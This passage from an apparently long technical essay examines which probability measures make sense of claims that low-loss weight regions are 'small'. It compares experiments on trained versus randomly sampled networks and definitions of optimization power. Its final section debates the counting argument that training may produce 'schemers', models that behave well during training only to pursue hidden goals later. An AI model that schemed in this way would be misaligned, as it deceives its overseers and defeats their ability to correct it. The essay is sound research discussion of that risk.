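The two samples were very similar. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the random ones. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. For the most common functions, the frequencies in the two samples usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of about 10^−30. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for several other optimizers and for data that included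 film reviews and photographs of clothing. The match became closer as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

Randomizing 20% of the training labels made the agreement between trained and random networks much worse. The average error was then 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for random ones. Training still found nearly all the functions that were likely under random weights, but the functions common to both samples accounted for only 24.3% of the training runs.

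Mingard and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the measure of the weights that compute a function from the measure of the starting weights from which training reaches it. If the first varies by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions, the second will probably vary roughly with it, even if training itself favors some functions. With random labels, the functions differ less in the first measure, so any such bias in training matters more.

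Such preferences also appeared with clean labels. When Mingard and colleagues trained the same network with Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. The measure on random weights doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't explain this difference.

Their random networks are also idealized. The Gaussian distribution is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The researchers got the closest match by treating the labels as noisy numerical targets, which is not quite the same as keeping only weights that classify every image correctly. When they required correct classification directly, they had to estimate the probabilities by a rougher method, and the match was less close.

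### Guessing weights until they fit

With small training sets, researchers can draw random weights until some fit the data, without any approximation. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, called this "guess and check" and reported that the networks it found generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images using 2 to 32 training examples.

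The same network can also fit the training examples while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so good generalization was not inevitable. However, Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only within groups of similar training loss, after rescaling the weights, because enlarging a correct classifier's weights can lower its cross-entropy. In slides about the work, they acknowledge that SGD would perform much better without this grouping, since most guessed networks have higher losses.

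Chiang and colleagues also trained networks on larger training sets with methods that use no gradients, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping improvements. These networks generalized about as well as those trained by SGD. They note that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, because a search that improves step by step doesn't sample solutions in proportion to their volume.

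Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guessing experiments and traced the similarity between guessed and trained networks to poor initialization in training. With 16 examples of the digits 0 and 7 and weights between −1 and 1, trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guessed networks averaged 82.8%. Weights of this size produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the examples correctly, the loss and its gradients are tiny and SGD practically stops. With better-scaled initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

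The guessed networks did not improve. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies all the outputs by that number and leaves the predicted class unchanged. Drawing weights uniformly from −1 to 1 therefore gives each classifier the same probability as drawing them uniformly from −0.2 to 0.2. The scale of the initial weights still affects where training ends.

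Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly. Further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Peleg and Hein conclude that networks as good as the trained ones occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

Peleg and Hein dispute the grouping by loss as well. Chiang and colleagues divided a network's output by the product of its layers' norms. That product overstates how sensitive the output is to the input, by an amount that depends on the network's width. Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of the sensitivity itself. Among guessed networks with similar loss, wider ones were better under Chiang and colleagues' normalization but worse under Peleg and Hein's. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalization.

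By that standard, making networks wider improved networks trained with SGD but barely changed the guessed ones. The probability that a random network fitted the data stayed the same. Making networks deeper lowered this probability and the accuracy of guessed networks, while SGD-trained networks either got worse or stayed about the same. These experiments used at most 32 examples, because the compute needed for guessing grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

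### Typical networks that beat trained ones

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the Wang–Landau method to avoid the computation that guessing requires. "Entropy" here means the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss, training error or test error. On a simple task with points arranged in a spiral, the networks that made up most of the volume at zero training error had very high test accuracy, which rose with network depth.

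Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks. They used molecular dynamics, a method for simulating moving particles, and treated the weights as the particles' positions. The simulation estimates the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the test performance with the most volume often matched or exceeded that of carefully optimized SGD. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that the advantage is larger in narrower networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, it disappears in one of the tasks once the network is wide enough.

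Some of the networks were tiny. One had 116 weights and was trained on 40 points from a spiral, and another had 362 weights and was trained on 250 MNIST images. They had far fewer weights per training example than the networks in the guessing experiments.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a follow-up from the same group, examines networks that memorize their training data long before they generalize. The typical low-loss networks had an even larger advantage in this setting. The paper compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it gets stuck as a glass, with gradient-based optimizers lowering the loss too quickly and getting trapped at solutions that generalize badly.

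### More data, smaller gap

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data could explain the conflict between Peleg and Hein's results and those of Yang and colleagues. They trained networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes. For each case they estimated how many weight settings with no training errors had each level of test accuracy, and took the most common level as the result of random sampling. They compared this level with the test accuracy of networks trained by a method that updates real-valued weights but uses only the signs of those weights to compute the outputs.

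For the base network on MNIST, random sampling gave 28.5%, 66.6% and 75.0% as the training set grew. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step, gave 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%. The gap shrank from 30.2 points to 16.6 and then 13.5. The table gives the gaps for all the networks, in percentage points.

| Data and network | Full batch: 30 | 300 | 600 | SGD: 30 | 300 | 600 |
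|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing. All twelve gaps shrank as the number of examples rose from 30 to 300, but four widened between 300 and 600. Each of those four increases was smaller than the variation between training runs, so they may be noise.

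The gaps also shrink partly because both accuracies are approaching 100%. If we compare error rates, the base network on MNIST makes 1.7 times as many errors under random sampling as under full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Over the same range, the ratio also rises for the other two MNIST networks, but it falls for all three networks on Fashion-MNIST. So on MNIST, whether more data reduces the advantage of training depends on whether we measure that advantage by the gap in accuracy or the ratio of error rates.

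Training beat random sampling by at least 5.4 points throughout the table, while Yang and colleagues often found no gap or one that favoured random sampling. The number of examples alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 250 examples, fewer than the larger sets here, but that was about one example for every 1.4 weights. Even with 600 examples, the base network had one for every 127 weights. The ratio of data to weights may matter more than the amount of data, which would also fit Yang and colleagues' finding that narrower networks show a larger advantage.

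Pakman and colleagues can't say what share of all settings fits the data. They also restricted each estimate to a range of test accuracies 10 points wide around the peak. Most of the trained networks lie outside that range, so the estimates don't show how rare such accurate solutions are. Within the range, the density fell off more steeply on both sides of the peak as the data grew, so the solutions became more alike in test accuracy.

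### Solutions are good or bad only for a given target function

Despite their results, Pakman and colleagues argue that using volume as a basic explanation is "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a network generalizes well depends on data outside the training set, so the training data and architecture alone don't determine how much volume the good solutions fill.

The proportion of good solutions in the fitting volume depends on which function is correct, even when the weights, the training data and the measure stay the same. For the single unit with two binary inputs, both the constant 0 and AND fitted when the three training labels were all 0, with shares of 13/48 and 1/48. Good solutions therefore make up 93% of the fitting volume if the constant 0 is correct, and 7% if AND is correct.

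Pakman and colleagues would start from the simplicity bias of random weights, which one can define without a target. On their account, good solutions fill a large volume when the target is simple. Their objection doesn't affect the experiments, since each experiment uses a particular task with its own test data, but it does mean that a result for one task can't establish the volume hypothesis for an architecture in general.

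### When random solutions provably generalize

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result for ordinary volume in a box. Consider all ReLU networks of width W and depth D with weights between −M and M, keep those that match every training label to within a tolerance τ, and choose one uniformly. Suppose also that some smaller network, of width w and depth d, matches the true function to within τ/2. With high probability, the chance that the chosen network misses by more than τ on a new input is then at most about

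wdWD/n,

where n is the number of examples and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

The proof works because a huge number of weight settings make the large network imitate the small one. Earlier proofs for deep networks counted these settings, which required weights from a finite set because exact copies have zero volume when the weights are continuous. Madhow and Wang let each weight vary slightly and show that the output stays within the tolerance.

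The bound gives no guarantee for training sets of 32 or 600 examples, because with W = 100, D = 5, w = 5 and d = 2, the product wdWD is 5,000 even without the constants. It does show that a random solution can generalize with fewer examples than the large network has weights (about 40,000 here).

For any fixed number of examples, the bound also weakens as the network gets wider. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that, in its theoretical model, the volume hypothesis fails when width is large compared with depth and holds when depth is large compared with width. Peleg and Hein's results fit this pattern, since only the trained networks benefited from greater width. The gaps for full-batch gradient descent in Pakman and colleagues' table also fit it, since they are smaller for the deeper network than for the base network in all six comparisons. Their results for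 the wider network are mixed.

### Could the reference measure explain the disagreements?

| Study | Reference measure | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues | Initialization distribution on functions, for very wide networks | 10,000 in the main experiment | Training and random weights nearly agree |
| Chiang and colleagues | Uniform distribution on a box of weights | 2 to 32 | Similar at equal normalized loss |
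| Peleg and Hein | Uniform and Gaussian initialization distributions | Up to 32 | Training is better |
| Yang and colleagues | Volume in weight space | 40 and 250 in two of the tasks | Typical networks are often as good or better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Count of binary settings | 30 to 600 | Training is better, usually by less with more data |

The measure doesn't explain why Chiang and colleagues disagree with Peleg and Hein. Both groups used the same measure in the experiment where trained and guessed networks were about equally good, and the result changed when Peleg and Hein improved the training. Guessed networks also had similar test accuracies whether their weights were drawn from a uniform or a Gaussian distribution.

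Pakman and colleagues' count could differ more from the other measures. In the perceptron, a region of positive volume can contain no binary settings, so the typical binary solution need not resemble the typical real-valued one. Someone would have to apply both measures to the same architecture and data to find out how much this matters here.

The studies also measured different sets of networks. Guess and check accepts any network that classifies all the training examples correctly, and Pakman and colleagues count weight settings with no training errors. Yang and colleagues look at networks with low training loss, which is a stricter condition when the weights are bounded. Among the networks Chiang and colleagues guessed, those with lower loss generalized better, though all of them classified the training examples perfectly. So under the same measure, a typical low-loss network could generalize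 better than a typical network with no training errors.

The pushforward of the initialization distribution through training predicts the results of training by construction, because it gives each set of final weights the probability that a run starts somewhere that leads there. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating this probability for a particular behaviour by measuring the region of starting weights that produce it, using the training Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones). Comparing the result with the probability that the initialization distribution gives to the region where training ends would test the volume hypothesis directly.

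## Which measure fits which claim about optimization

Flint's definition requires a target that is small relative to its basin of attraction, but it doesn't say how small. One commenter asked whether a system would still count as optimizing if its target contained every possible state except one. Setting a threshold would require a measure for comparing the sizes of the target and the basin.

Another commenter pointed out that whether a system counts as optimizing also depends on how one defines the basin, even if the system's behavior stays the same. Flint excludes the capped bottle because the target and the basin both consist of states with the water inside the bottle. Suppose the bottle stands in a sealed room and has a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. The bottle is still not an optimizing system if the basin includes only states with all the water inside, but it is one if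 the basin also includes states with some molecules loose in the room, because they all eventually end up inside.

We can remove this freedom by always taking the largest basin, meaning every starting point from which the system reaches the target. That is the usual meaning of the term in dynamical systems theory. The largest basin includes the loose molecules if the cap is one-way and excludes them if it is ordinary. For the two-weight network under gradient flow, it is the whole plane except the line a = −b. Comparing its size with the target's still takes a measure. (Dimension would be enough for the hyperbola, which is a curve in a plane, but every tolerance band has the same dimension as the plane.)

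The second commenter would drop the size condition and call any system a strong optimizer if it brings nearly everything in the basin to the target. This avoids the need to choose a measure, but it ignores how hard the target is to reach. Training a network to a loss that 99% of random weights already achieve would count as equally strong optimization as training it to a loss that almost none achieve.

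### What would happen without training

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the measure as a prior that gives the "unoptimized probabilities" of outcomes, which narrows the choice of measure. For most optimizers, we can only guess at those probabilities. But a neural network trained for zero steps keeps its initial weights, so its prior measure is the initialization distribution.

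With this default distribution, a run that ends at loss ℓ scores −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability that untrained weights have a loss of at most ℓ. A training procedure's score is the average over many runs. If ties in the loss have probability zero, a procedure with no training steps averages 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, because P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A procedure that averages 1.5 bits is therefore only slightly better than no training.

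The argument for the initialization distribution has limits. Researchers designed the Glorot and He schemes to make training work, so an untrained network is already a product of some optimization. If we wanted to exclude that too, we would have no obvious distribution to use. Fine-tuning, meanwhile, starts from the weights of a pretrained network, so the score measures only the optimization done during fine-tuning, even though most of it may have happened during pretraining.

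The score also doesn't measure how hard the search was. At ε = 0.01, the two-weight network scores 134 bits if its initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and 5.2 bits if the standard deviation is 1, although the same gradient flow trains it in both cases. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that climbing a single hill seems easier than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the two targets are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied that the score only integrates over a measure and doesn't describe the space relative to a particular search method.

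### After training, the target is nearly everything

*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) raises a puzzle about using probability to measure size in the smallness condition. If a system reliably reaches its target, the target is probable and therefore large by this measure. Yet probability seems the natural choice, because an arbitrary space of configurations has no canonical notion of size.

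In the two-weight example, if the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the band at ε = 0.01 has a probability of 3.4 × 10^−41 at the start of training. After a long run of gradient flow, its probability is almost 1. If we measure size by where training ends, the target's size is therefore almost 1 and the score is close to zero bits. A more reliable training method would make the target larger and the score even lower.

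The team's formal construction suggests a way to resolve the puzzle. It assigns probabilities to trajectories, which here are complete training runs, and derives the probability of a state at a given time from the trajectories that pass through it at that time. A single probability measure on runs therefore gives both the initialization distribution and the distribution after training. "Training hits a small target" means that the target is improbable at the first step and probable at the last. The puzzle arises only if we use the last step's distribution for both probabilities.

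A commenter on the research note similarly proposed measuring the target by its likelihood in the absence of any agent. A member of the team was sympathetic but had two reservations. It can be hard to say what would happen without the agent. And once we know an optimizer is present, we no longer find the target improbable, so by this definition the system would stop being an optimizing system.

Neither reservation is serious for a training run. The zero-step run supplies the missing comparison, and its probabilities stay the same when we learn that the actual run took a million steps. Learning the random seed would change them, because a computer generates its "random" initial weights from the seed. Anyone who knows the seed can work out the exact starting point, so the distribution shrinks to that point. The initialization distribution therefore describes a training procedure over many possible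 seeds rather than one particular run.

We also need both distributions to decide whether an outcome is evidence of optimization. Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared this to a common mistake with p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be by chance. Suppose we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good occurs by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the outcome is both with and without optimization. With standard Gaussian weights, landing in the band is about 37 times as probable after a long run of training as before it.

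### Why entropy doesn't remove the choice

Another commenter suggested measuring optimization by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The better the optimizer, the less we would learn by finding out exactly where the system ended up. The team replied that in continuous spaces this still requires a choice similar to choosing a reference measure, though it seems to avoid one.

For a probability density q, the differential entropy is

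h(q) = −∫ q(w) log₂ q(w) dw.

Differential entropy can be negative, and it depends on the coordinates. Two independent Gaussian weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, have a joint differential entropy of −2.5 bits. If we measure both weights in units of 0.1, the entropy becomes 4.1 bits, although our knowledge of the network is the same.

A nonlinear change of parameters can reverse a comparison of entropies. Suppose one training method leaves the weight a uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and another leaves it uniformly distributed between 3 and 3.5. The entropies are 0 bits and −1 bit, so the second method appears to constrain the weight more tightly. If we describe the same weight by p = a³, the entropies are about 2.7 and 4.0 bits, so the first method does.

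Relative entropy solves the coordinate problem by comparing q with a second density m:

D(q‖m) = ∫ q(w) log₂ (q(w)/m(w)) dw.

A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, but we still have to choose m. The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived this expression, with the opposite sign, by treating a continuous space as the limit of ever finer sets of discrete points, with m as the limiting density of the points. His derivation shows why a formula for continuous entropy needs m, but not which m to use for neural networks. Applied literally to 32-bit floating-point weights, it would make m the density of storable settings, which is roughly proportional to 1/|w| for each weight, rather than the distribution from which training starts.

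Relative entropy also contains Yudkowsky's score. Suppose training always ends inside a band B, and let m_B be the measure m restricted to B and rescaled so that its total is 1. Then

D(q‖m) = −log₂ m(B) + D(q‖m_B).

The first term is the score for the band. The second is zero if training picks points inside the band in proportion to m, and positive otherwise. Relative entropy therefore measures both how small the band is under m and how unevenly training samples within it. For the two-weight network, it is at least 134 bits or at least 5.2 bits, depending on which of the two Gaussians we use as m. If m is the distribution after training, the relative entropy is zero.

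In the limit, gradient flow ends exactly on the hyperbola, which has probability zero under every Gaussian. The relative entropy is therefore infinite, no matter how training spreads its solutions along the curve. A finite value requires either a tolerance or a finite set of weights.

### Four questions and the measures they need

People who call a low-loss set small may be asking any of several questions. Each needs its own measure.

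| Question | Measure | What would make it the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| How surprising would success be without training? | The distribution of starting weights that the run used | The claim is about more than one starting scheme, or includes earlier training |
| How many bits specify the solution? | The measure behind the code that sender and receiver share | The receiver uses another code, such as a fixed number of bits per weight |
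| How much disturbance does a trained network tolerate? | The distribution of the disturbances around the trained weights | Real disturbances have a different size or shape |
| How strongly do the data constrain behaviour? | A distribution over functions that reflects expectations before the data | It treats unseen answers as unrelated to the seen ones, or training strongly favours functions it makes rare |

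Ordinary volume can be a misleading measure of tolerance, even in two dimensions. At ε = 0.01, the local volume in the two-weight example is 0.243 around both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). But if we add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each weight, the network at (1, 1) stays in the band 99.96% of the time, while the one at (10, 0.1) stays there only 38% of the time, because an error in b changes the product ten times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1).

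If the noise is instead 2% of each weight's size, both networks stay in the band 99.96% of the time. So which solution is more robust depends on the type of noise. The mismatch can be far worse in high dimensions, because a few long directions can account for most of a region's volume and random noise rarely points along them.

The earlier example of a single unit with two binary inputs and three training labels of 0 applies to the fourth question. Under random weights, those labels reduce the probability of a 1 at the remaining input from 50% to 7%, while under the uniform measure on functions the probability stays at 50%. The uniform measure gives the correct number of functions that fit the labels, but it is the wrong measure for predicting what a network with random weights will do on an input outside the training set.

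### Counting functions, parameters or programs

The choice of measure decides much of a dispute about whether advanced AI will be prone to "scheming", which means behaving well during training only because this helps it pursue some hidden goal later. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, discusses a counting argument for expecting this. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour now is a means to it. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

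Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In the parody, there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalize, because a network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize but can do almost anything on new inputs if it only has to fit the training data. Training should therefore produce a network that overfits, but trained networks regularly generalize.

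Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from problems to answers. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit all 992 training problems. The share of those that also get more than half of the remaining problems right is about 10^−185,000,000. If all fitting functions were equally likely, the network almost certainly would not generalize.

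Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. They also reject an attempt to rescue the argument by applying indifference only to goals, which would make sense if an AI had a separate "goal slot" that explained the rest of its behaviour. They expect training to produce a collection of habits suited to particular situations, which people may or may not summarize as a goal. If goals are only summaries of behaviour, counting goals has the same flaw as counting functions.

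The best reply to the parody is to concede that functions are the wrong things to count, and to count programs instead. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who defends a version of the counting argument, gives the example of a learner that can fit points on a line by memorizing them or by computing the line. Many programs compute the line, including copies of the simplest one padded with comments or unused bits. According to Hubinger, the mistake is to count all of these as one way, which makes memorization seem more likely because there seem to be many ways to memorize the points. A count of programs favours the line, so the parody doesn't necessarily defeat the counting argument.

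In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes puts the same idea in terms of simplicity. A shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value. If programs have N bits and specifying a behaviour takes only k of them, at least 2^(N−k) of the 2^N programs produce it, a share of at least 2^(−k). Counting programs therefore gives nearly the same result as favouring short ones.

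An invented example applies this to scheming. Suppose that a model with the intended goal takes 100 bits to specify, and that there are 2^20 (about a million) kinds of schemer, each with a different goal. If each kind takes 110 bits, schemers together have a share of 2^−90, which is 1,024 times that of the intended model. If each takes 125 bits, their share is 2^−105, or 1/32 of the intended model's. Whether schemers have the larger share depends on both the number of possible goals and the extra bits that scheming takes, so the argument requires an estimate of each.

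Another commenter on the essay doubts that counting possibilities matters once we weight them. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is near 0.6. The commenter also cites an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The AI learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new data. Byrnes answers that such game-playing systems are far too simple to scheme. More varied training data would not rule out a hidden goal in an AI capable of scheming, since a schemer would give the right answers on those data too.

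Belrose objects that training adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed structure rather than searching through programs of varying length, so a measure on programs may have little to do with the result. In Belrose's view, "lots of ways" to scheme can only mean that networks that scheme have a high measure, and anyone who makes that claim has to name the measure and defend it. Belrose prefers the distribution over functions that random initial weights produce, which tends to favour functions that change slowly as the input changes. Belrose thinks this bias counts against scheming, which would require a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues.

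Hubinger would also count over the actual weights, but thinks nobody understands weight space well enough to do it properly. Both sides reject a uniform measure on functions and would accept some version of a measure on weights, but they disagree about whether programs are a useful substitute in the meantime. A measure on programs correctly predicts generalization, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because the initialization distribution often predicts it too, and the two measures can differ elsewhere, as they do for XOR in the single-unit example.

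The dispute continued in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), which compares these arguments to Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle, which depends on how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

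A commenter responded with a definite measure, which counts every way of filling an enormous transformer's weights with floating-point numbers. The commenter expects only a tiny fraction of the settings that produce a superintelligent AI to produce a friendly one. The essay's author found this a more reasonable starting point but replied with an analogy. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs. The author still allows that counting gives some evidence, but thinks the evidence is weaker the further the count is from how people train these systems.

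The commenter's measure is well defined, but training doesn't start from it, because common initialization schemes don't fill weights with random bits. Even a count weighted by the initialization distribution would give only one of the two factors that Scherlis and Belrose use to compare regions. The other factor is how strongly training favours individual points in each region. The commenter agrees that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.

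A forecast that training will produce schemers is a claim about the distribution after training. Nobody has measured what share of a large language model's well-performing weight settings would scheme, or how much training raises their probability. Belrose and Pope's parody shows that a larger number of functions doesn't imply a higher probability, which removes one reason to expect schemers. It doesn't by itself justify their estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate depends on separate claims about which functions networks tend to learn, and Teney and colleagues found that these tendencies vary with the architecture.
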